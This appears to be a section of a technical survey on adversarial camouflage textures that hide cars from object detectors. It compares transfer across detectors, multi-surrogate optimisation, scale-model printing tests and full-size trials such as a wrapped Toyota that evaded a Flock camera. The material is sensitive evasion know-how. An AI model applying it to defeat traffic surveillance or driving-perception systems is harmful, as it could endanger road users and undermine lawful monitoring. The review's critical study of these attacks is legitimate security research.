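| Surrogate (success rate, %) | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
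| None (plain car) | 5.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| RetinaNet | 90.3 | 47.7 | 20.2 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 94.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 71.0 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 69.1 | 83.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 72.0 | 86.7 | 96.7 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 88.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.7 | 48.7 | 36.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 99.9 |

Transfer between detectors is asymmetric. Textures made against the two YOLO detectors work fairly well on all the detectors. Textures made against RetinaNet or Faster R-CNN work very well on both of those detectors and on Mask R-CNN and Deformable DETR, but poorly on YOLOv5. This is likely because those four detectors usually have a ResNet backbone and the YOLO models don't. The texture made against Faster R-CNN was even more effective on RetinaNet and Deformable DETR than on Faster R-CNN itself.

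PhyCamo's advantage over older attacks is modest. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, its mean success rate on the five unseen detectors was 76%. The rate was 71% for Boosting, an attack that shifts a detector's attention from the object to the background, and 68% for ACTIVE's loss. About 60% of PhyCamo's lead over ACTIVE comes from its results on YOLOv5.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the older attacks with the mesh renderer, keeping only their main losses, so that the renderer would not affect the comparison. This is reasonable, but it may understate how well the older attacks work. FCA's loss, optimized against YOLOv3, reached only 6.7% on YOLOv5 in this test, while the FCA paper reported 87.67% on the same detector and CARLA dataset. The main tables compare only complete methods, so they don't show how much of PhyCamo's gain comes from the encoder loss, the random transformations or the extra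 images.

### Optimizing against several detectors at once

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, from May 2026, optimizes one texture against four surrogates: YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. Its team chose them by computing the cosine similarity between each pair of detectors' gradients with respect to the same picture. The selection starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest similarity to any chosen detector is lowest. For example, a candidate with similarities of 0.2 and 0.2 to the first pair is chosen over one with 0.3 and 0.1, because its highest similarity is 0.2 rather than 0.3.

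The detection loss lowers the confidence of every predicted box that has an IoU above 0.3 with the true box, whatever its label. A feature loss also acts inside the network, on the intermediate feature maps:

$$L_{fea}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\Big(1+\mu_l^{2}+\sqrt{\sigma_l^{2}+\epsilon}\Big)$$

For feature map *l*, *μ<sub>l</sub>* is the mean and *σ<sub>l</sub>*² the variance of the values over the car, and *ε* is a tiny constant. Suppose four values on the car are 0, 0, 0 and 8. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 3.46, and the loss is log(8.46) = 2.14. If the texture changes all four values to 1, the loss falls to 0.69. The detector then receives weaker features, with no peak marking the car.

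Gradients from different surrogates often conflict, just as those from different camera angles do. The program divides the texture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, because two detectors may disagree about the doors and agree about the roof. For each patch, it puts the surrogates' gradients in the columns of a matrix *G* and factors their products as *G*ᵀ*G* = *V*Σ*V*ᵀ. It then replaces *G* with

$$G'=G\,\sqrt{\bar\lambda}\;V\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,V^{\top}$$

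where *λ̄* is the average of the eigenvalues in Σ. The new gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and each stays as close as possible to its original direction. The paper calls this orthogonal gradient alignment.

Suppose detector A's gradient is (4, 0) and detector B's is (−1, 1). Their plain average is (1.5, 0.5), and a step against it helps fool A but makes B detect the car more easily. After alignment, the gradients are (2.94, 0.59) and (−0.59, 2.94), and their average is (1.18, 1.77). A step against this average helps fool both detectors. The program also gives more weight to detectors that are still hard to fool.

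The aligned gradients always have length √*λ̄*, so the length of their weighted sum does not depend on how much the original gradients disagreed. The paper's claim that alignment shortens the step where detectors conflict strongly, making the optimization more cautious, therefore doesn't follow from the formula.

The method also stops the smoothness penalty from blurring panels that the current camera can't see. It hides random blocks of the texture during optimization so that the attack doesn't depend on a few spots.

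The tests used 20 CARLA locations held out from the optimization, at distances of 5 to 40 meters and elevations from 0° to 50°. An attack counts as a success when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. The table shows the results of removing one part at a time.

| Version (success rate, %) | Four surrogates | Unseen convolutional | Unseen transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.0 |
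| No detection loss | 40.7 | 41.7 | 47.0 |
| No feature loss | 57.9 | 68.8 | 64.9 |
| No smoothness penalty | 63.7 | 67.9 | 66.5 |
| Gradient alignment without patches | 62.9 | 71.0 | 73.7 |
| No protection for hidden panels | 66.6 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| No random hiding | 70.0 | 75.9 | 73.4 |

The texture works slightly better on unseen detectors than on the surrogates, probably because the selection picked difficult surrogates. Some detectors are harder to fool whether or not the texture was optimized against them, as a smaller experiment in the same paper shows. With only Swin-T and YOLOv3 as surrogates, the attack reduced Swin-T's AP from 93.8% with plain paint to 41.5%. AP fell further on two unseen detectors, from 80.7% to 16.6% on DINO and from 89.8% to 21.8% on Cascade R-CNN.

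The feature loss, which the team presents as the part that improves transfer, makes the attack stronger in general, with no sign of a special benefit for unseen networks. Removing it weakens the attack by 13 points on unseen convolutional detectors, 15 on unseen transformers and 19 on the surrogates.

The choice of surrogate detectors matters more than their number. A texture optimized against two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred much less well than one optimized against a less similar pair. Adding a third and then a fourth surrogate improved transfer each time, but adding RTMDet as a fifth made little difference because its gradients resembled those of the surrogates already included. With a single surrogate, the Swin-T texture transferred better to convolutional detectors than the YOLOv3 texture did. The proposed explanation is that Swin-T's gradients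 are more similar to those detectors' gradients. A single surrogate should therefore resemble the likely targets, and multiple surrogates should differ from one another.

To rule out its physically based renderer as the cause of its lead, the team re-optimized several earlier attacks in that renderer. The earlier attacks improved but remained weaker than the new method, partly because they used one surrogate instead of four. The team's own single-surrogate textures also did poorly on ConvNeXt and RTMDet, despite the better renderer. Gradient-combining methods borrowed from attacks on image files, such as dropping the conflicting parts of each gradient, did worse than alignment.

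This is the best evidence so far that one texture can fool very different detectors. The method needs more computation because every step runs four networks forward and backward. The advantage applies only to the public detectors in the team's pool, and the attacker still has to guess which of them resemble the target.

### Recent detectors and shared training data

The newest detectors in these tables are from 2022, including YOLOv7 and RTMDet, and PADetBench adds YOLOv8 from 2023. Results on more recent detectors are scarce, but ACTIVE's small lead over random noise on YOLOv8 gives some reason to expect weaker transfer to them.

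Full-coverage car textures appear not to have been tested on open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever the user describes in words. The closest result, for GDINO-Tiny, used flat patches on pictures of people. A texture that makes a detector call a car a truck may achieve little against one searching for "any vehicle". A texture that removes the bounding box might still work, but nobody has shown this for cars.

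The ACTIVE, RAUCA, CNCA and gradient calibration tests may also overstate transfer to proprietary systems, because their surrogate and unseen detectors were all trained on COCO. These detectors learned from the same mix of car models and camera angles, and from the same annotators' habits in drawing boxes. A manufacturer's own driving footage would show far more cars from road level. Some of the measured transfer may therefore come from a weakness particular to networks trained on COCO.

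PhyCamo's results partly answer this objection. Success rates on unseen detectors ranged from 20% to nearly 100%, so a texture can fail on a different network even when the detectors were probably trained on the same data. This shows that the tests aren't trivially easy, but it doesn't measure the effect of different training data.

The most direct check is to train the same network on two datasets and test one texture on both versions. Suryanto's team did this with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. ACTIVE's tile reduced the share of car pixels labeled correctly from 89.8% to 23.5% in the version trained on COCO, and from 90.7% to 17.5% in the version trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The texture worked slightly better on the version trained on Cityscapes.

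This result is encouraging for an attacker, but it covers one network and one public dataset, and segmentation is a different task. Apart from one commercial camera, discussed with the trials on full-size cars, the evidence for transfer comes from public networks. If that evidence overstates how well a texture transfers to a target system, the amount is unknown, and an attacker could find it out only by testing the texture on that system.

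## Tests with printed textures on scale-model cars

In most papers on car camouflage, the "real-world" tests use model cars between 1/24 and 1/10 of full size. The researchers print the texture on stickers, cover the model with them and photograph it with a phone.

Cost is the main reason for testing on scale models. Li and colleagues, who used an HP color printer, cite budget and time. Zhou and colleagues tested the most paint jobs, and repeating their study at full size would take six wraps and a plain car. They also photographed each car from as high as 60 degrees above the horizontal. With a full-size car 10 meters away, the camera would have to be nearly nine meters above the car, which would require a drone or a crane. With a model, one person can hold the phone in position and swap the cars in the same spot before the light changes. Safety matters less, because a full-size car parked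 on private ground endangers nobody.

### Six studies side by side

| Study | Model car | Photos per paint job | Stated distance | Lighting | Detectors | Mean AP@0.5, plain → textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suryanto (ACTIVE) | 1:10 Tesla Model 3 | 240 | 5 to 12.5 m | five places | 5 | 0.918 → 0.301 |
| Zhou and colleagues (RAUCA's extension) | 1:12 Audi E-Tron | 576 | 5 and 10 cm | sunlight, shadow, darkness | 6 | 0.924 → 0.448 |
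| Lyu and colleagues (CNCA) | 1:12 Audi E-Tron | 96 | not given | not given | 5 | 0.758 → 0.433 |
| Li and colleagues (FPA) | 1:24 Audi Q5 | 100 | three, not specified | three places | 4 | 0.976 → 0.387 |
| Liang and colleagues (gradient calibration) | 1:24 Audi E-Tron | not given | three, not specified | not given | not given | graph only |
| Lou and colleagues (R-PGA) | 1:24 Audi Q5 | about 1,200 | 20 to 50 cm | strong, normal, low | 1 | 0.913 → 0.284 |

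The last column averages the scores over each study's detectors. R-PGA's figure comes from YOLOv3 alone, the surrogate for that texture, so it does not measure transfer to other detectors. Wang and colleagues' earlier toy-car test of FCA, with 144 photographs per version, used a different measure.

The five studies that reported numbers found that their textures cut AP by 43% to 69%. Nearly all of ACTIVE's scores are exact multiples of 1/240, so they are in effect the share of photographs in which the detector found the car. YOLOv3 found the plain Tesla in 218 of 240 photographs and the textured one in 21. YOLOv7, which was not used in the optimization, found the plain car in 228 and the textured one in 117.

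### Camera distance at small scale

A model photographed from a proportionally shorter distance fills the same share of the picture as the real car. If the scale is 1:*s* and the camera is *d* away, the equivalent full-size distance is *s* × *d*. A camera 10 cm from a 1:12 model is therefore equivalent to one 1.2 meters from the real car.

That makes the distances in the RAUCA study hard to believe. A 1:12 E-Tron is about 41 cm long. A phone's main camera captures a width about 1.5 times its distance from the subject, so a picture taken from 10 cm covers 15 cm, just over a third of the car's side. At 5 cm it covers 7.5 cm, about the width of one door. If the team measured from the middle of the car, a camera 5 cm away in a side view would be inside the model. Yet six detectors averaged an AP of 0.924 on the plain car.

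The most likely explanation is that the published distances are wrong. Zhou and colleagues used distances of 5 and 10 meters in CARLA, which become 42 and 83 cm at 1:12 scale. At those distances, the car's side would fill about 65% and 33% of the picture's width. The description of the camera angles contains a similar error. It gives "eight azimuths per 15°", but the stated total of 576 photographs requires 24 directions, one every 15 degrees.

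ACTIVE's distances look wrong in the other direction. A 1:10 Tesla is about 47 cm long, so photographing it from 5 to 12.5 meters would be like photographing a real car from 50 to 125 meters. The model would fill only 6% to 2.5% of the picture's width, or about 40 to 16 pixels in a picture shrunk to 640 pixels wide, and the detectors would probably have missed many more of the plain cars. The distances match those in Suryanto's CARLA test, so they are probably full-size equivalents, with the phone 0.5 to 1.25 meters from the model.

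The R-PGA distances are plausible as stated, since 20 to 50 cm from a 1:24 model corresponds to 4.8 to 12 meters from a real car. If these readings are right, none of the three tests covers the distance of about 40 meters at which a driving system should detect a stopped car. A test with a 1:24 model could cover it with the camera about 1.7 meters away.

Camera height matters as much, because these textures work worst from ground level in simulation. ACTIVE's photographs were all taken from elevations between 0° and 30°, and a quarter of RAUCA's were taken from 0°. Lou and colleagues used only 30° and 60°. At 30°, a camera at the full-size equivalent of 12 meters away is six meters higher than the car, so their result applies to a camera on a pole and is little evidence about one behind a windshield. Liang and colleagues found that their texture was weaker at low angles both in CARLA and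 when printed. They also saw AP fall as the camera moved away, and suggest that the detector itself was getting weaker.

### From CARLA to the printed model

The next table compares each texture's effect on its surrogate in CARLA with its effect once printed.

| Texture, surrogate | CARLA, plain → textured | Reduction | Printed model, plain → textured | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUCA's extension, YOLOv3 | 0.591 → 0.012 | 98% | 0.863 → 0.298 | 65% |
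| R-PGA, YOLOv3 | 0.525 → 0.023 | 96% | 0.913 → 0.284 | 69% |
| FPA, YOLOv5 | 0.979 → 0.088 | 91% | 0.995 → 0.442 | 56% |
| ACTIVE, YOLOv3 | 0.860 → 0.226 | 74% | 0.908 → 0.088 | 90% |
| CNCA, YOLOv3 | 0.712 → 0.485 | 32% | 0.705 → 0.363 | 49% |

The CARLA figures for RAUCA's extension come from the test in new weather. Those for ACTIVE come from the test on five new cars, including a Tesla Model 3.

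The three textures that almost completely hid the simulated car lost about a third of their effect in print, so some of that effect evidently depended on the simulator. ACTIVE and CNCA did better in print than in CARLA. CNCA probably did so because its CARLA pictures include darkness and dense fog, which hide any pattern. For ACTIVE, Suryanto's team printed the texture with the strongest attack, which may not be the one in the simulator comparison. But the scale model was seen only from low angles, which normally favor the detector, so a 90% reduction is still surprising.

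Other teams could not reproduce ACTIVE's result. With its texture, YOLOv3 had an AP of 0.427 in the photographs by Zhou and colleagues and 0.328 in those by Lou and colleagues, compared with 0.088 in ACTIVE's own study. The studies used different cars, phones and versions of YOLOv3, so it is unclear from these numbers which difference mattered.

### Rival textures on the same model

Three of the studies printed older textures as well as their own.

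| AP@0.5 on printed models | Zhou and colleagues, mean of six detectors | Li and colleagues, mean of four | Lou and colleagues, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.913 |
| DAS | 0.905 | not tested | not tested |
| FCA | 0.744 | 0.768 | not tested |
| DTA | 0.667 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| ACTIVE | 0.497 | 0.686 | 0.328 |
| RAUCA | 0.477 | 0.536 | not tested |
| RAUCA's extension | 0.448 | not tested | 0.345 |
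| Gradient calibration | not tested | not tested | 0.562 |
| FPA | not tested | 0.387 | not tested |
| R-PGA | not tested | not tested | 0.284 |

Each team's own texture performed best, as usual. ACTIVE beat DTA and FCA in every study that compared them, which agrees with the simulator tests. Two of the studies ranked FCA and DTA in opposite orders.

The leads are much smaller with printed textures than in CARLA. RAUCA's extension beat ACTIVE by about 15 points on average over six detectors in CARLA, but by only five when printed. In Lou and colleagues' table, R-PGA leads ACTIVE, the second-best method, by 4.4 points. They report a lead of 6.1 points because they treat RAUCA's extension as second best. They did not print PGA, R-PGA's predecessor and its closest competitor on YOLOv3 in CARLA, so the photographs can't show whether relighting, R-PGA's main addition to PGA, helps on a real surface.

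ACTIVE may have done so well in that study because the model car was an Audi Q5. FCA, RAUCA and gradient calibration produce UV textures, and their published versions fit the Audi E-Tron. Unless the team computed new versions, the printed panels would not have lined up with the Q5's body. ACTIVE's repeated tile fits any car equally well. This mismatch also affects FCA and RAUCA in the FPA test, which used a Q5 too. The RAUCA study used a model E-Tron, which gave the UV textures the advantage.

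Lighting changed the ranking too. R-PGA's study gives separate scores for each condition.

| YOLOv3 AP@0.5 on the 1:24 model | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 |
| Gradient calibration | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 |
| RAUCA's extension | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 |

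In normal light, the gradient calibration texture worked as well as ACTIVE's, but in low light it had almost no effect. This may be because its optimization pasted an evenly lit car onto CARLA backgrounds. All the textures except DTA worked best in normal light, so a study that tests only in those conditions will overestimate how well most of them work in general.

### Missing controls

All six studies photographed a plain car for comparison, but its surface differs from the textured car's as well as its pattern. The plain model has factory paint or bare plastic, while the textured one has a layer of stickers. A model covered in plain stickers would show how much the change of surface matters, but none of the five studies with published scores includes one, nor do any of them test a random pattern or ordinary camouflage. In Suryanto's simulator tests, ordinary camouflage alone lowered YOLOv3's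 AP by 30 points, so part of every drop in the printed tests may come from the car looking strange.

The closest thing to a placebo is DAS in the RAUCA study. Its stickers lowered the average AP by only two points, and YOLOv3 detected the DAS car slightly more often than the plain one. So stickers alone don't hide a model car. But DAS leaves much of the body uncovered, and a full-coverage random pattern might have a larger effect.

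The detector also has to recognize the plain model as a car. In the FPA study it nearly always did, with scores from 0.930 to 0.995. In the CNCA study, YOLOX scored only 0.619 on the plain model and YOLOv3 0.705. The same laboratory later photographed a model of the same car at the same scale for the RAUCA study, and those detectors scored 0.881 and 0.863. Something about the earlier photographs, perhaps distance or background, made even the plain model hard to detect, which leaves less room to measure an attack's effect.

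Lyu and colleagues also describe printing five kinds of camouflage, but they report scores only for the plain car and their own texture, CNCA. Their printed test therefore shows that CNCA works to some degree, but not how it compares with the other four.

### One print per texture

Some of these comparisons are uncertain because they use few photographs. With 100 photographs and a detector that finds the car about half the time, chance alone can shift the result by up to ten points either way. With 1,200 photographs, the margin is about three points. FPA's 14-point lead over RAUCA on YOLOv5 is therefore only moderately convincing. The five-point gap in the RAUCA study looks small, but it is based on 576 photographs per car.

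Even this is too generous, since it treats the photographs as independent. Pictures taken 15 degrees apart show the same stickers in the same light. More importantly, each team seems to have made only one printed car per texture. If the printer's black ink was running low, or someone put the door sticker on crooked, the same error appears in every photograph of the affected part, and taking more pictures doesn't help. A second print of the same texture, applied by someone else, would give a rough idea of how much the results vary, and it would need only a few sheets of sticker paper.

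### Ink, gloss and small panels

A desktop printer can't reproduce the brightest screen colors at any size. Li and colleagues found that leaving out their penalty for unprintable colors gave a brighter texture that lost a lot of its detail in printing. They did not photograph printed versions with and without the penalty, so the size of the benefit in a real photograph is unknown. A full-size wrap would have different, possibly smaller, color errors because it would be printed on vinyl by a different machine with other inks, and usually covered with a clear protective film. None of the six papers reports comparing the printed colors with the intended ones, which would be an easy way to separate color errors from other causes of failure.

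Fine detail is less of a problem because the printer is sharper than the detector's input. A printed dot 0.1 mm wide on a 1:24 model corresponds to 2.4 mm on a real car, while one pixel of a 640-pixel picture taken from 5 meters away covers about 12 mm.

Model tests and real wraps may differ most in gloss. Zhou and colleagues changed the simulated car's finish to match their fairly matte stickers. This makes their simulator match their own model more closely, but probably makes it less accurate for a glossy vinyl wrap, whose reflections could cover parts of the pattern as they covered FCA's in Unreal Engine. A phone held near a model can also block light and appear in any shiny panel. A phone 15 cm tall, held 20 cm from a 1:24 car, takes up as much of the car's surroundings as a 3.6-meter board held 4.8 meters from a real one.

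Installers heat vinyl to stretch it around curves, but paper stickers do not stretch. A fender that curves over 50 cm on a real car curves over 2 cm at 1:24, so the paper has to crease or be cut. Li and colleagues cut out sections of the print and glued them to the matching parts of the model. Misplacing a sticker by one millimeter is equivalent to an error of 2.4 cm on the real car at 1:24, or 1.2 cm at 1:12. A careful installer should place a full-size wrap more accurately than that, but the wrap has to fit around door gaps, handles and a fuel flap, while a sticker can run straight across the shallow grooves of a model.

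These tests probably underestimate how effective a precisely fitted UV texture could be because the stickers are applied by hand, but the scale models' simplified bodies and matte surfaces probably lead to overestimates.

### Blur, backgrounds and motion

A close-up of a scale-model car has less of the scene in focus than the matching photograph of a full-size car, because the camera lens is not scaled down with the car. Suppose a phone with a lens opening 4 mm wide focuses on the near end of a 1:24 car from 20 cm. In a picture 640 pixels wide, a point 10 cm farther back blurs across about three pixels. In the matching photograph of a full-size car, taken from 4.8 meters, the blur is about a tenth of a pixel. The blur softens both the pattern and the car's own features, so it could make the car either easier or harder to detect.

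The ground is also out of scale. Next to a 1:24 car, 5 cm grass is equivalent to grass 1.2 m high, and a 1 cm pebble to a 24 cm rock. Detectors use the surroundings to some extent, so a car on giant gravel may be a little harder to recognize than one on a road. Most of the plain models scored high, which suggests that this is a minor problem for ordinary paint. It could matter more for a textured car whose confidence is already close to the threshold, because a small further drop might remove the box.

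All these tests also use still photographs of a stationary car. A traffic camera records compressed video, often at low resolution, and a moving car adds motion blur. Blur could wash out the pattern, but could also weaken the cues from wheels and windows that help the detector find the car. None of the six studies tested this by towing a model past a camera, although this would be easy to do.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* tests its attack without printing the textures. The team estimated the depth of scenes in COCO photographs, 3D-printed the scenes and projected the pictures onto them. Faster R-CNN's confidence stayed almost the same for the unaltered vehicles, which suggests that the projection itself had little effect on detection, and dropped clearly for the camouflaged ones. The test shows that the attack still works when photographed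 again, but because a projected picture includes its own light and shadow, it does not establish whether ink on a car body would have the same effect.

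## Tests on full-size cars

A full-size wrap can show what a scale model can't, such as how a large printer reproduces the colors, how vinyl sits on a curved door and how the pattern appears on camera from ten meters away. It also requires a car, a lot of vinyl and somewhere to drive, and few researchers have done it. Two trials tested ground-level visible-light cameras that detect cars in single images. In the first, a printed pattern kept two SUVs from being detected in about three quarters of the photographs. In the second, a commercial camera still detected a Toyota with its whole body wrapped.

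### A Volvo and a Volkswagen

Huang, Gao and colleagues introduced an attack called UPC in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019), which they presented at CVPR in 2020. They mainly wanted to hide people, but added a short car trial to check that the method worked on another category. "Universal" means that one pattern should work on every member of a category, so every car could carry the same print.

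UPC attacks Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector that CAC also attacked. UPC pastes a flat pattern onto training photographs, without a 3D model of a car, and randomly varies the lighting, the viewpoint and how the material stretches. For the first 100 rounds it attacks only the region proposal network, so that the detector suggests fewer areas and places them badly. Then it also attacks the classifier and the part of the network that adjusts the boxes.

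The team wanted the pattern to pass for a decorative paint job. After every update, the program therefore pulls each pixel back toward a natural picture *I*:

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\infty}\big(\delta^{t-1}+\Delta\delta,\;I,\;\epsilon\big)$$

Here *δ* is the pattern, Δ*δ* is the latest change to it and *ε* is the largest difference allowed at any pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 in the natural picture and *ε* is 0.10, its final brightness must be between 0.40 and 0.60.

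Huang and colleagues put the pattern on a champagne Volvo XC60 and a white Volkswagen Tiguan. They left the windows, lights and tires uncovered so they could still drive the cars normally. They took 120 photographs in five places, from 8 to 12 meters away, and recorded a video from the same angles. The detector found the plain cars every time. With the pattern on, it correctly detected a car in 29 of the 120 photographs (24%) and 120 of the 453 video frames (26%). In the published examples it labeled both cars "bird", so in at least some of these failures it still drew a box around the car but gave it the wrong label.

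A detection counted if the detector gave the right label with a confidence of at least 0.5, wherever it drew the box. Faster R-CNN's default threshold in that study was 0.8, so using 0.5 let more detections count and made the test harder for the team's attack.

The trial's biggest weakness is its narrow range of angles. The team photographed the car only from within 45 degrees of one direction, a quarter of the circle around it, and the paper doesn't identify that direction. If it was the side, they never photographed the front or rear head-on, and if it was the front, they never photographed the side squarely. So the trial can't show whether the pattern works from all around the car, which is the point of covering the whole body.

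The sample is also small. If the team divided the photographs evenly, it took 12 of each car in each place. At 30 frames per second, 453 frames make about 15 seconds of video, and neighboring frames are nearly identical. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues took 4,032 photographs of their seven model cars.

The tests on full-size cars did not include a random or ordinary pattern as a control. Huang and colleagues ran that control on people, and clothing printed with natural pictures lowered detection by at most three points. The result may be different for cars, since ordinary camouflage had a much larger effect on them in simulator tests by Suryanto's team.

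UPC is much less effective against other detectors. Huang and colleagues measured this only on simulated walking people, using patterns made against two versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones.

| People still detected (%) | No pattern | Pattern made with VGG-16 | Pattern made with ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 95 | 4 | 10 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 99 | 78 | 6 |
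| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50, trained on COCO | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| YOLOv3 | 100 | 69 | 71 |
| RetinaNet | 100 | 72 | 49 |

A pattern that leaves YOLOv3 detecting about 70% of people would be little use against an unknown camera, though the team describes this as good transfer. For the first pattern, changing only the backbone raised detection from 4% to 78%. The car result of 24% probably comes from a detector the team had optimized against, so it is closer to a best case than to a forecast for a camera on the street.

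### The search behind noRecognition

The second trial is a demonstration without a published protocol, and the details come from news reports. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity researcher in Kansas City, runs noRecognition, a project that generates patterns for clothing and, so far, one car. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error, generates a pattern and tests it against detection software. If the software still finds the object, the model adjusts the pattern and tries again.

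CAMOU used the same basic idea in 2019, with 300 simulator evaluations. Swearingen has run 31.7 million digital tests on 11 computer-vision models over the year he spent on the project, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026).

Swearingen told the magazine that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me" and that he is now looking for one pattern that works on many models at once. This fits the published research, in which textures nearly always work better on their surrogate than on most unseen detectors. Several outlets repeated the claim that noRecognition defeats all 11 models, but his comments suggest he may have needed a different pattern for each one.

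It is also unclear how closely those 11 models match the software in the Flock camera. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, lists the software behind Flock's license-plate readers among the models Swearingen fooled, while TechSpot refers only to software used in systems associated with Flock. All 11 models are open source. A company that starts from an open-source network usually retrains it on its own footage, so a pattern that fools the public version may not fool the company's product.

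Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) notes that the project publishes little about how the patterns work. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera operators can't train their software on them. This makes sense for his purpose, but it prevents others from repeating his test.

### The Toyota in August and in September

Swearingen announced the car test in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. With help from Donut Media, an automotive YouTube channel, he had wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a live camera made by Flock, which sells automated license-plate readers to police departments. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing, according to Cluley. Swearingen said the test had proved the wrap effective, though the wheels were a challenge.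 Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

A fuller account followed in September, in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras*. It describes three stages.

| Yaris | Response of the Flock camera |
|---|---|
| Plain paint | Detected the car with over 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the body | Still detected the car, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
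| Pattern on the body and windows | Did not trigger |

The August reports didn't mention covered windows. Swearingen's claim of success probably referred to the last stage, which makes the demonstration much less impressive than the first headlines suggested.

Swearingen says that the camera saves a picture only if it is at least 75% confident that it sees a car, so the wrap had to bring the score below 75%. That figure comes only from him, and neither Carscoops account includes a response from Flock. If it is right, the body wrap may have lowered the score considerably without pushing it under the threshold. After a drop from 92% to 78%, for example, the camera would still save the picture, just as it would if the wrap had no effect. Carscoops gives no scores for the wrapped car.

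Basic details are also missing, such as how many times the car passed the camera in each stage, its speed and the lighting. The number of passes matters because a single pass without a trigger is compatible with almost any detection rate, while twenty in a row without one would mean the rate was probably below about 14%.

The more serious gap is the lack of a control for the windows. Covering them hid the glass and also added more of the pattern, and either change could have stopped the camera from triggering. A Yaris with plain white vinyl over its windows would have separated the two effects. The pattern may have done very little, and the camera may not detect a car without visible windows.

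### Why wheels and windows matter

Nearly all the simulated textures leave the windows and wheels bare, because a driver has to see out and paint doesn't stay on tires. On a hatchback about 3.8 meters long, the wheels and side windows make up roughly a third of the side view. Cars come in every color, but from the side almost all of them have dark windows above two dark wheels. A detector trained on photographs of many cars is therefore likely to rely on those features more than on paint.

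Earlier findings support this. CAC's attention maps centered on the wheels, and Liang and colleagues attributed their texture's weakness when viewed from road level to the tires. UPC's tests on people show how much one remaining cue can matter. In photographs of standing people, the detector found 59% of those who wore the pattern on seven parts of their clothing and accessories, and 17% of those who wore it on eight.

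A texture can still fool a detector when the wheels and windows are bare. UPC hid the Volvo and the Volkswagen in most photographs with the glass and tires in full view. The difference is probably that Huang and colleagues could use their detector's internals to find a pattern that outweighed those cues, while Swearingen had no access to the internals of Flock's detector. An attacker who doesn't know how much weight a detector gives to wheels can't tell how strong the pattern on the doors has to be.

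Camera height also matters. From well above the car, the roof and hood fill much of the picture and the body hides most of each wheel. From a meter or two above the road, both wheels on one side are fully visible.

Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras look at a car's wheels, heat signature and general shape. If they do use heat, a printed color pattern can't change the heat signature. Many license-plate cameras also use an infrared flash at night, and printed inks can look quite different under infrared than in daylight. Nobody has reported testing the Yaris in the dark.

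### Other full-size trials since 2024

*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-controlled trial on real cars. It used infrared cameras, so its patterns have little in common with printed color textures, but its design is still a useful comparison. The team filmed two Mercedes-Benz A200L cars in outdoor and underground parking lots, each with no stickers, with randomly shaped stickers and with the adversarial ones. They sampled 3,688 images from 30 videos, with the camera one to two meters above the ground, and ran the same comparison in simulation and on 1:24 scale models.

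| Cars that Faster R-CNN missed (%) | Simulation | 1:24 model | Full-size car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stickers | 2.10 | 19.08 | 0.66 |
| Random stickers | 18.26 | 35.37 | 6.21 |
| Adversarial stickers | 96.31 | 84.86 | 91.49 |

After an hour with the engines off, the rate for the adversarial stickers fell only to 88.42%. The random stickers served as a control, which the visible-light trials lack, and they show that not just any odd-looking car would have escaped detection. The adversarial stickers were on the doors, roof, hood and rear, so this attack also succeeded with bare wheels and windows. The team again had access to the detector's internals.

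This is also one of the few studies to compare scale models directly with a real car. The scale models understated the attack's effect because the detector already missed a fifth of them when they were plain. After subtracting the effect of random stickers, the adversarial design accounts for 49 percentage points on the scale models and 85 on the real car. The comparison may not carry over to visible light, since the team had to warm the models with hot water to imitate a running engine. But it suggests that tests on scale models can either overstate or understate an attack's effect on real cars.

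In 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested a printed visible-light camouflage on a full-size Audi. They also photographed the car in its ordinary paint and in their earlier CNCA texture, but not in a random texture. They optimized the new camouflage against BEVFormer, a 3D perception network that merges several camera views, so the trial measures something other than whether a detector misses a car in a single image. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested paper patches on or around real vehicles, both parked and moving, with cameras 40 to 60 meters overhead.

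### The cost of driving a wrapped car

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that full coverage works better than partial coverage but can make a vehicle harder to operate. It also reports that full-color vinyl wraps start at about $2,000. At that price, testing six textures on full-size cars, the number Zhou and colleagues compared on models, would cost at least $12,000 for the wraps alone.

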